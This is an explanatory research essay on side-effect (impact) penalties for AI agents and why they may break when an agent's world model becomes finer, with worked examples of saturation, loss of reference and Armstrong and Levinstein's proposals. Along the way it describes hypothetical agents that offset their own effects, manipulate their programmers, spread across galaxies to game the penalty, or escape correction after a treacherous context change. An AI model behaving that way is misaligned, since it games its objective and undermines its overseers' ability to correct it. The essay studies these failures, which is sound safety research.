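# Measuring an AI's side effects on macrostates, and whether the measure survives a finer world model

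## Side-effect penalties, macrostates and the ways a world model improves

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent makes to its surroundings and that its task did not require. The usual example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its shortest path. If the robot's designers reward it only for delivering the box, breaking the vase does not reduce its reward, and it will do so whenever that saves a second or two. Anyone who gives such an order assumes that the rest of the room should stay roughly as it was. An impact penalty is meant to include that expectation in the robot's objective by lowering its score in proportion to how much its action changes the world.

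Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explained in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* why penalizing the robot for breaking the vase is not enough. The room holds many other things it could damage, such as sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers only the box gives no weight to anything else. They also suggested that a penalty on change in general would do more good than harm, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random change is more likely to be for the worse.

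Side-effect penalties come from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. Much of the early work used small simulated grids, but researchers have since turned to language-model agents. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether such agents will use fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at evaluation time.

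### The penalty and its scaling factor

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general objective as

U = u − μR

Here U is the quantity the agent maximises. The first term, u, is the task score. R is the penalty, which grows with the difference between the world as the agent leaves it and the world as it would otherwise have been. The scaling factor μ sets how much task score the agent loses per unit of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u but not R, because an agent with an unlimited task score could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain.

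An invented example shows the effect of μ. Suppose that walking straight through the vase gives u = 1 and R = 5. Walking round it gives u = 0.95 and R = 1, because even the careful route scuffs the floor. Standing still gives u = 0 and R = 0. The robot prefers the detour to breaking the vase when 0.95 − μ is greater than 1 − 5μ, which means μ is above 0.0125. It prefers the detour to standing still when μ is below 0.95. So the robot breaks the vase if μ is below 0.0125, takes the detour its designers intended if μ is between 0.0125 and 0.95, and stands still if μ is above 0.95.

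A penalty of this kind still permits damage that the task needs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette whatever its reward. Under a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette if the reward is large enough, but the second or two it would save by walking into the vase is too small a gain to justify the penalty for breaking it.

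In the invented example, the workable range for μ is wide and easy to calculate, but real designers don't know where the range lies or whether it exists. They could start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this is safe. A designer might take a million small steps through the do-nothing range, then skip all the safe values in the next step and reach a dangerous one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, added that the factor usually has to convert units too, because there is no natural way to convert between impact and task score.

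The trade-off shows up in current systems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with language-model agents that do favours for other agents, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents into it. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The penalty reduced useful work even in this easy case, where the researchers had named the harm in advance.

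### What the agent's action is compared with

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists three things an agent needs to calculate R: a default world to compare with, called the baseline, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. R needs a baseline because people walk into rooms and flowers wilt whatever the robot does, and the robot should not be penalized for those changes. Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each has a known fault.

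The simplest baseline is the initial state, the room as it was when the robot started. A robot that compares everything with that state has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so under this baseline the agent took it off the belt before the customer could reach it.

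Armstrong and Levinstein preferred to use the world in which the AI had never been switched on as the baseline. To make the comparison well defined, they imagined a start signal that travels down a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks it. R then compares the probabilities of various futures given that the signal arrived with their probabilities given that it did not. This baseline creates an incentive that researchers call offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues showed it with a similar baseline, in which the agent is present but does nothing from the start. Their agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

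The third baseline, inaction from now on, is what would happen if the agent stopped acting at this moment. The agent is penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But stopping can itself be disastrous. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. R then measures distance from a crash, so ordinary safe driving counts as a large impact.

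Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field still needs a better baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as the usual baseline in this literature. Whichever baseline designers pick, R compares two descriptions of the world, so the result depends on what those descriptions contain.

### World models, microstates and macrostates

Those descriptions come from the agent's world model, its internal account of which states are possible and how actions change them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, found the term applied loosely to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and defined it as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used a narrower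 definition that suits impact penalties better. They define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a.

The entities and variables in such a model make up its ontology. A model of the vase room might contain objects with positions, or pixels, or atoms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that if designers define an agent's goal in terms of its ontology, the goal may become undefined when the agent replaces that ontology with another. The same can happen to an impact penalty, because R also refers to states. The choice of variables matters even within a single model. Amodei and colleagues mentioned a spinning fan, whose state is constant if the model records "fan on" but keeps changing if the model records the angle of the blades.

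Physicists describe this choice with the terms microstate and macrostate. A microstate is a complete description at the finest level. For a gas of n molecules, it takes 6n numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. A macrostate describes the same gas by a few large-scale variables such as temperature, pressure and volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) states that every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, while a single macrostate covers a great many microstates. For example, swapping two molecules changes the microstate but leaves the temperature and pressure the same.

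A coarse-graining is a map that sends each microstate to its macrostate. It partitions the microstates, which means that each one belongs to exactly one group. For example, if a microstate records only whether each of four labelled molecules is in the left or right half of a box, there are sixteen microstates. If the macrostate is the number of molecules on the left, there are five macrostates, containing 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates.

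Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, stressed that the experimenter chooses which variables describe a gas, and that two experimenters who choose different sets can assign different entropies to the same arrangement of atoms without either being wrong. A bad choice of variables can make an impact penalty miss harmful side effects. Lindner and colleagues described a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. Mass is a good large-scale variable, but it does not distinguish oxygen from poison, so the AI may settle on a process that releases a small amount of something toxic.

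### The hope

If an agent computes R over microstates, learning more can make the penalty useless. Arbital's *Low impact* describes how an agent with a detailed enough model would find that every action affects everything, so the penalty would no longer favour one action over another. Computing R over macrostates seems to avoid this problem. A robot that crosses a room displaces a huge number of air molecules, but the air is in the same macrostate before and after, so R can ignore the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a similar penalty over a very long list of large-scale variables.

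A penalty over macrostates is meant to rank actions the same way before and after the agent learns more. Let R₁ be the penalty under the agent's present model and R₂ the penalty under its improved one. For any two actions a and b, R₁(a) < R₁(b) should hold exactly when R₂(a) < R₂(b).

The agent's behaviour can change even if the ranking of penalties stays the same, because μ is a fixed number. If an improved model multiplied every penalty by 100, the ranking would not change, but the agent would behave as if μ were 100 times larger. In the vase room, a sensible μ of 0.1 would have the effect of a μ of 10, and the robot would never leave its corner.

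### Finer description, better prediction and finer control

"Learning more" can mean that an agent distinguishes more states, forecasts the same states more accurately, or can bring about outcomes it couldn't before. A penalty may hold up under one of these gains and fail under another, so any later idea for a stable penalty has to work under all three.

One way a world model improves is by describing the world in finer detail. At first the robot's camera registers the vase only as standing or broken. A sharper camera also registers hairline cracks, the water level and the pattern of dust on the shelf, so the single state "standing" splits into thousands. Walking past the vase stirs the dust, so an action that used to leave the room's state unchanged now changes it every time.

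Jaynes imagined the same thing happening to chemists. In his example, two kinds of argon are identical except that one of them dissolves in an element nobody has discovered yet. Chemists would count mixing the two as no change before the discovery and as a real change afterwards, even though the atoms move the same way. Designers may not be able to prevent such splits in an AI. Lindner and colleagues warned that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and that its designers would then lose control over how fine the features are.

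Better prediction doesn't change the list of states. The vase is still either standing or broken, but suppose the robot now goes out on an errand and may leave the front door open, letting in wind that could knock the vase over. A robot that knows little about draughts might put the chance of a fall at 10% with the door open and 5% with it shut, a difference of five percentage points. Once it understands how air moves through the house, it might put the chances at 90% and 1%. The measured impact of leaving the door open rises to 89 points, and in this case the designers should welcome the increase.

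But an agent that predicts better also foresees more consequences nobody cares about. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that poor forecasting helps their approach, since an agent that cannot predict an outcome will assign it similar probabilities with and without the AI. Lindner and colleagues expected agents that predict very well to be more prone to inaction. They still advised against limiting prediction, because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

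There are mathematical grounds for expecting this second gain. Richens and colleagues considered agents that can carry out goals made of up to n successive steps, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who knows how such an agent acts can recover the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

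For a transition with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.25 when n is 10 and about 0.024 when n is 1,000. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate models. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. The original theorem takes the set of states as given, so while it gives us reason to expect more capable agents to predict better, it does not by itself give us reason to expect them to describe the world in finer detail.

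A robot's control can become finer while its states and forecasts stay the same. For example, the macrostate "vase standing on the shelf" includes both a vase in the middle of the shelf and a vase with a third of its base over the edge. A clumsy robot leaves the vase somewhere in that range by chance, while a more precise one can choose how far it hangs over the edge. A penalty based only on the present macrostate doesn't detect the overhang, even though the next slammed door will bring the vase down.

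The extreme case is a thought experiment James Clerk Maxwell described in 1867. A demon works a shutter between a hot gas and a cold one and lets only the fastest molecules through from the cold side. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder, though nobody has done work on either. The demon changes the temperatures, which are macroscopic variables, by choosing among individual molecules. Physicists and philosophers still argue over what would stop such a demon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jaynes pointed to a milder version in which one experimenter tracks a chosen set of variables and a second secretly manipulates a variable outside that set. The first may then see what looks like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics.

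## How a penalty fails when the description becomes finer

A finer description can break an impact penalty in three ways. In saturation, every action gets the same penalty. In loss of reference, the penalty falls to zero because the new model no longer contains the things it measured. In domination by irrelevant detail, the penalty still differs between actions, but mostly because of their effects on things nobody cares about, such as air currents.

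### Saturation

The simplest measure of impact counts the variables an action affects. In an Arbital entry, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the moving atoms in a twitching thumb send out gravitational ripples, which will eventually exert a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy. An agent that knows this will count all of those atoms as affected whatever it does, so every action gets the maximum count.

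Measuring how far an action shifts probabilities seems more forgiving, but that measure can saturate too. A standard choice is total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same states x, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no state is possible under both.

Suppose a robot can either cross a hallway or do nothing, and its model records only whether the hallway door is open or closed at the end of the day. If the robot does nothing, each outcome has probability 0.5. If it crosses, the door ends the day open with probability 0.9 and closed with probability 0.1. The distance between these two distributions is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Now suppose a better camera lets the model also record wheel tracks in the dust, which the robot always leaves when it crosses and nothing else makes.

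| States in the model | Baseline | After crossing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| open; closed | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.9; 0.1 | 0.4 |
| open without tracks; open with tracks; closed | 0.5; 0; 0.5 | 0; 0.9; 0.1 | 0.9 |
| open without tracks; open with tracks; closed without tracks; closed with tracks | 0.5; 0; 0.5; 0 | 0; 0.9; 0; 0.1 | 1 |

Splitting a state can never lower the distance. The change in a macrostate's probability is the sum of the changes in the microstates inside it. If those changes all go in the same direction, the coarse and fine descriptions give the same total. If some go up and others go down, they partly cancel in the coarse description, while the fine one counts each of them in full. For any macrostate m,

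|P(m) − Q(m)| ≤ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the microstates x in m

Adding this up over all the macrostates shows that the coarse distance is at most the fine one.

The distance reaches 1 in the last row because the tracks show whether the robot crossed. Any other action that leaves its own trace also gets a distance of 1, even one that only moves the chance of an open door from 0.5 to 0.55 and has a distance of 0.05 in the coarse description. The distance is still at least 0.98 if the microscopic details can be used to tell whether the robot acted with at most a 1% chance of error either way.

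Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, ran into this problem when he tried to compare worlds with and without a newly built AI. He considered adding up the differences between each possible world's probabilities in the two cases. But each world either contains the AI at work or does not, so the AI's presence alone makes that world's probability close to zero in one of the cases. Other traces also spread quickly. Armstrong remarked that if the plant in his back garden were a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. He suggested grouping together worlds that are alike apart from such traces, which is a form of coarse-graining.

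### What an agent does when every penalty is equal

If R equals the same number c for every action, the agent's objective is u − μc. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which score is highest, so the agent picks the action with the highest task score, as it would with no penalty.

In the vase room, a well-chosen μ made the robot take the detour. Suppose a finer model gives both routes a penalty of 1, while standing still matches the baseline and gets 0. The robot's score becomes 1 − μ for walking through the vase, 0.95 − μ for the detour and 0 for standing still. The robot breaks the vase if μ is below 1 and stands still if μ is above 1, so no value of μ makes it take the detour.

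The problem is worse if the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the robot on. The robot's transistors move electrons whatever it does, so standing still then has a penalty of 1 as well, and the robot breaks the vase at every value of μ.

Agents in small simulations have behaved this way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described a grid in which an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently, while another route left it movable. Krakovna's team penalised the agent for being unable to return to the starting state, but both routes left it on the far side of the box with no way to do so. The penalty was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent pushed the box into the corner just as an unpenalised agent did. A crude yes-or-no measure caused this tie, whereas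 a finer model caused the one in the hallway example, but the effect on the agent's choice is the same.

### Why saturation can appear late

A penalty may appear to work for a long time before it saturates. Arbital describes an AI whose causal model during training has only a few links from its actions to the rest of the world. Most actions seem to leave most things unaffected, so the penalty favours careful plans and the designers see the behaviour they wanted. Later the AI adopts a model in which everything it does influences every particle its effects could ever reach. The penalty then stops distinguishing between plans, possibly after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Yudkowsky calls this kind of shift a treacherous context change.

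Designers have had little chance to look for the problem in detailed models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) noted that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require an observable state.

Learned world models also make basic errors about the effects of actions. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) tested several on two tasks, Push and Peg, by slightly altering the agent's actions and checking whether the models predicted the difference. Some did worse than a forecast that ignored the alteration. One model, trained with added noise, generally did best but probably exaggerated the immediate effects of small alterations in Push. A penalty computed from such models reflects their mistakes as well as the agent's impact, so good results with them are weak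 evidence of how the penalty will behave with an accurate, detailed model.

### Loss of reference

In the hallway example, each old state corresponds to a group of new ones, so the probability of an open door is the sum of the probabilities of its finer versions. But sometimes a new model no longer includes the old entities, and then there may be no such probabilities to add up. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argued that researchers had treated the link between goals and ontologies as one problem when it was many problems of different difficulty. Changes in granularity were one broad category of these problems.

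Arbital gives the example of a penalty on the total expected movement of all atoms, compared with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Once the agent concludes that the world contains quarks and no atoms, this penalty is zero whatever the agent does. Raising μ doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero, so the robot in the vase room would still walk through the vase.

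A person who learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, but a program may have no rule for making that connection. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical agent built to make diamonds. Its model stores each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. A universe made of quarks contains no such objects, so every outcome in it has the same utility. The agent therefore disregards that universe and acts on the remote possibility that it lives in a universe of fundamental atoms, where an enormous computer is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows.

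An impact penalty on type-6 objects would fail in a similar way. The agent would limit its impact on the far-fetched atomic universe, but the penalty wouldn't restrain it in the universe it believes is real.

Large-scale variables are vulnerable too, because their definitions often refer to small-scale things. De Blanc described an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. In the agent's classical model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature. A quantum model may not include atoms, in which case the agent cannot calculate the temperature. The new model therefore needs a new map from microstates to macrostates.

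A penalty can fail even without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks. People go through something similar when their beliefs change. Naiff and Goel pointed out that someone who loses their faith may come to see private blasphemy, once a very serious act, as having little impact.

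### A distance measure for every model

One response is to define impact so that it applies to any model the agent might adopt. Arbital supposes a language for describing possible universes in which every model comes with a distance between outcomes. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the penalty for another policy π is proportional to

E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ]

The penalty is the expected distance between the outcome o when the agent does nothing and the outcome when it follows π. It would measure how far atoms move in a model made of atoms, and how far quarks move in a model made of quarks. It would also work for much simpler models, such as one of chess moves, so designers could observe how the penalty behaves early in development.

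Such a rule would prevent loss of reference. It would also prevent the saturation that comes from counting every affected particle equally, because a tiny movement would add only a tiny distance. But someone has to find a rule that picks out a sensible distance in models nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky assumed one for the sake of argument and remarked that the requirement already sounded far from trivial.

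Even with the rule, the agent could find bad ways to keep the distance small. Asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, it might try to keep the yearly number of deaths the same as before the cure. It might edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. Or it might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to where it would otherwise have been. Chaotic systems such as the weather are a further problem because small disturbances in them soon grow.

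### Domination by irrelevant detail

A distance based on particle movement mostly measures whatever matter moves most, which for a robot crossing a room is mainly air. Suppose the robot's model divides the air into small cells, and R counts every cell and every piece of an object that ends up different. The direct route disturbs 100,000 cells and breaks the vase into ten pieces, so R is 100,010. The detour leaves the vase whole but is 5% longer and disturbs 105,000 cells, so R is 105,000. The direct route now has both the higher task score and the lower penalty, so the robot never takes the detour, and the penalty now favors breaking the vase. Waste heat could have the same effect.

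Using larger variables does not necessarily help. Naiff and Goel retold an argument of Armstrong's about an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that within a billion years the planets will be in noticeably different orbits. Compared with that displaced mass, killing every human would be a trivial impact. Planets are already macroscopic, so a penalty also has to use variables that people care about and weight each sensibly.

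That seems to bring human values back into a measure meant to avoid them. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure independent of human values probably could not be useful. She cited another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a great deal if the water is special in some way, and we can distinguish the two cases only by people's preferences. She suggested that preferences could enter the measure through the choice of representation or the weights.

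The objection is that designers who have to teach an AI all this might as well teach it human values in general. Krakovna was unsure how to answer, but thought a separate term for low impact might make the objective easier to interpret. Naiff and Goel replied that people agree more about impact than about value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel proposed using the highest impact anyone assigns. This is cautious, but it would bring back saturation if enough people each cared about a different small thing.

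### Limiting what the agent can perceive

Another way to remove irrelevant detail is to keep the agent from perceiving it. If its sensors cannot register air molecules, states that differ only in where those molecules are will look the same to it, as they do to us. The limits of the sensors act as a coarse-graining, so nobody has to list what to ignore.

But some harmful changes are just as hard to perceive. A poisonous gas may be invisible and odorless, so an agent with roughly human senses could fill a room with it and detect no change. Telling poisonous air from harmless air takes information about molecules, the kind the designers were trying to keep out.

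Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, described a simulated robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model records which squares are oily, a planning program can find a better plan in which the truck cleans up a few of them. Without that variable, the program could not represent the harm, and a person could not directly tell it to avoid the harm. Klassen and colleagues therefore wanted learned models to have richer vocabularies, though they accepted that some of the side effects these expose would be irrelevant. One method they discussed minimises the number of variables a plan changes. That count can be informative in the truck's world because researchers chose the variables by hand, but the same kind of count saturates once a model includes every particle.

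Descriptions can also be too coarse in today's systems. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software tools, lets developers label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a census of 98,291 tools by Trofimov and Novikov, who found that such labels are widespread but too coarse to show what a particular call does.

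Limited senses may not keep an agent's world model coarse, because the agent could infer effects it can't sense. Nobody has felt the gravitational pull of a twitching thumb on a distant star, but we know about it from physics. An agent with a poor camera could learn about it from a physics textbook.

### Research on penalties under a changing model

In 2023, Naiff and Goel described the general problem that an agent's judgement of what counts as low impact may drift away from people's as the agent learns more about the world. They borrowed the term "model splintering" for the way a concept can become ill-defined when the model behind it changes. They considered the problem as important as choosing a baseline or a measure, but found the literature on it lacking. They proposed restating existing penalties for agents with imperfect models, analysing how each behaves under a formal account of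 refinement, and testing them in toy worlds.

To get around the problem, they also suggested letting the agent learn its world model first, then training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact without altering the model. The classifier and the model stay matched as long as the model is fixed. If the agent later refines its model, the classifier may receive descriptions unlike those it was trained on.

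Later work approaches this problem but does not solve it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, assumes that the agent's world model stays fixed and that only its beliefs about the current state change. It notes that real agents also revise their world models, but does not cover that case.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that revises its model. In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and some of the snakes escape. The governor has to change his beliefs about what causes what. The formal framework, however, fixes the full set of variables from the start, including utility. The agent can learn that one variable affects another, but its utility never loses its meaning, and no variable splits into finer ones.

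The online forum LessWrong lists posts under the heading *Impact Regularization*, with posts as recent as June 2026. None of the listed posts written since Naiff and Goel's review mentions finer world models in its title, though some may discuss them in the text.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals. It replaces the fixed scaling factor with one, μ, that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Adjusting μ could help if a finer world model multiplied every penalty by the same number, but not if it made every penalty equal.

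## Penalising changes in a long list of large-scale variables

Designers could fix a list of large-scale variables in advance to try to keep a finer world model from changing what counts as impact. The penalty would then depend on quantities such as prices and air pressures, however many particles the agent later learned to track. The most direct proposal of this kind is Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions".

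### Twenty billion questions

The proposal describes each possible world w by a world vector V_w, which lists the values of the chosen variables in that world. Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Continuous quantities such as pressure need rounding, since otherwise hardly any two worlds would match. Two worlds v and w are equivalent when they agree on the whole list:

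v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w

Each group of equivalent worlds is a cell, and these cells are the macrostates. Let X be the event that the AI's start signal arrives and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For each cell, the AI estimates the probability that the world ends up there if the AI is switched on and the probability if it is not. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all cells, so it lies between 0 and 1.

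Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the variables to be so broad and varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They thought this would take millions, if not billions, of variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the list, and 300 yes-or-no variables give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A harmful plan would have to keep every variable close to its baseline at once, so each new variable should make such a plan harder to find. They accepted that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to whatever it wanted, and they meant the list to catch an AI before it became that powerful.

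Nobody has to measure the variables, because they only define the cells and the AI works with its best estimates. The definitions can also be loose. For example, the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but its signal would still determine which cell that world belongs to. The list must exclude variables too closely tied to the AI itself, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

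Armstrong had defended an earlier version in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He was sure he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but would not know where to begin with a few million constraints of this kind. A commenter replied that a design too complicated to have obvious faults may still have faults. If a clever opponent had a 1% chance of finding a loophole at each attempt, and each attempt took a few days, the commenter expected the opponent to succeed within a year.

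### What the formula measures

The formula itself can give a tiny value of R even when every variable changes, as an invented list of 100 yes-or-no variables shows. Suppose the variables are independent and, without the AI, each has a probability of 0.5 of being "yes". There are 2¹⁰⁰ cells, each with a probability of about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. Then suppose an action raises the probability of "yes" to 0.6 for every variable. The cell in which all 100 answers are "yes" changes most, and its probability rises to 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. R is also about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, although the probability of "yes" has risen by ten percentage points for every variable.

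R cannot exceed the largest probability that any cell has, with or without the AI. If many variables are uncertain, every cell is improbable, and R stays close to zero until the AI concentrates much of the probability in one cell.

| Probability of "yes" for each variable after the action | R |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.9 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 | almost exactly 1 |

Making μ enormous would not solve this, because R also ranks actions badly. If an action makes one variable "yes" for certain and leaves the other 99 alone, R is 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, even if that variable is whether anyone is still alive. If an action raises the probability of "yes" by one percentage point for all 100 variables, R is 4.9 × 10⁻³⁰, about six times as much.

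Armstrong and Levinstein could reply that human extinction would change many variables, not just one. Suppose that 60 of the 100 variables record human activity and take fixed values once everyone is dead, while the other 40 record the weather and stay at 0.5. The most likely cell then has probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so R is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The AI's penalty for killing everyone is therefore still close to zero, because the weather is as unpredictable as before.

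The formula works much better with predictable variables. If each of 100 variables has a 99.99% chance of keeping its normal value, the cell in which everything is normal has a probability of 0.99. An AI that is certain to disturb even one variable reduces that cell's probability to zero, so R is about 0.99. Armstrong compared the list to a set of security cameras, where a guard should not ignore one broken camera because the others show no intruder.

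But Armstrong also wanted variables that respond chaotically to small disturbances, so that the AI couldn't foresee its trivial effects on them and the penalty wouldn't paralyse it. Chaotic variables are uncertain to begin with, so each one spreads the probability over more cells. Adding one fair coin flip that the AI doesn't influence halves R, and adding ten divides it by 1,024. A longer list can therefore weaken the penalty.

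Armstrong's 2012 version added up the differences over all cells, which gives twice the total variation distance. That measure has the opposite fault to R. When an action moves every variable from 0.5 to 0.6, increasing the number of variables from 100 to 1,000 raises the total variation distance from about 0.69 to above 0.99, but lowers R from 6.5 × 10⁻²³ to about 10⁻²²². Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, but did not specify one.

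### Scoring each variable separately

Naiff and Goel restated the proposal so that it compares variables instead of cells. Each feature function φᵢ turns a state of the world into a number, such as the pressure in Dhaka. If s is the state the agent brings about and b is the baseline state, one possible measure is

D = E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)| ]

For each possible outcome, the penalty takes the largest distance between any variable and its baseline value, then averages these distances over all outcomes.

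D is too sensitive when the list has 100 yes-or-no variables. If chance events in the two worlds are independent, at least one variable will almost certainly differ, so D is almost 1 even for an agent that does nothing. Letting the two worlds share their chance events lowers the score for doing nothing to 0. But an action that raises every variable's probability of being "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 still scores 0.99997, because each of the 100 variables has a 10% chance of changing.

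The solution is to estimate the probabilities first and subtract afterwards. Armstrong called for this order in 2012. He imagined an AI that suspects its activation will move a hurricane but doesn't know where. The AI knows that the worlds with and without its activation will differ greatly, but the probability of a hurricane in any particular town is the same in both. Lindner and colleagues also recommended comparing probabilities, averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned the idea into a working penalty.

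If designers compare the probability of each variable separately, moving all 100 from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a largest shift of 0.1 and a total shift of 10. Either number is far more informative than 6.5 × 10⁻²³, but the largest shift would be the same if only one variable had moved. The total includes every shift, so many trivial shifts can outweigh one disaster.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a measure that falls between the two. The method trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises changes to all the others. The penalty divides each change by the variable's range, squares the results, adds them up, takes the square root and multiplies by a constant λ. Moving 100 variables by a tenth of their range gives a penalty of λ, the same as moving one variable through its whole range. Dividing by the range stops a variable from dominating because its numbers are large, but it also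 gives every variable the same maximum penalty, whether or not anyone cares about it.

Scoring variables separately can miss changes in how they are correlated, which scoring the cells would detect. Suppose a factory has two safety valves that each fail 1% of the time, independently. An AI rewires them so that they always fail together. Each valve still fails 1% of the time, so a penalty on the separate probabilities is zero, but the chance that both fail has risen from 0.01% to 1%. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives an R of 0.0099. Designers could add "both valves fail" to a list of separate variables, but they would have to think of it first.

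### Undetectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed a measure that doesn't need a list. They argued that a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, and of whom no record survives, very likely had a low impact. In the same way, an AI has a low impact if nobody can later tell whether it was ever switched on.

They imagined an ideal detector with unlimited reasoning power that examines a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years ahead. The measure is

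R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

Here g is what the slice contains, b is background knowledge about the world, and P is the detector's probability. The AI cannot run such a detector, so E′ is the AI's estimate of what the detector would output. An R of zero means that the AI's effects are indistinguishable from noise.

A detector with access to all the data might always find some trace of the AI, however careful the AI was. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore considered giving the detector a random sample and asking how large a share of the data it needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. An AI that remakes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough. R in their formula is this share, so it rises as the AI becomes harder to detect. It would need the opposite sign to work as a penalty in U = u − μR.

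A better detector needs a smaller share of the records, whether the AI has taken over the world or been careful, as an invented example shows. Suppose the slice contains a million records. If the AI has taken over, each record multiplies the odds that it was switched on by 1.1, so the detector needs 25 records (0.0025% of the slice) for the odds to pass ten to one. If the AI was careful, each record multiplies the odds by only 1.0001, so the detector needs about 23,000 (2.3%). Suppose a better detector gets as much evidence from one record as the old one got from 100. It needs one record (0.0001%) if the AI has taken over and about 230 (0.023%) if the AI was careful.

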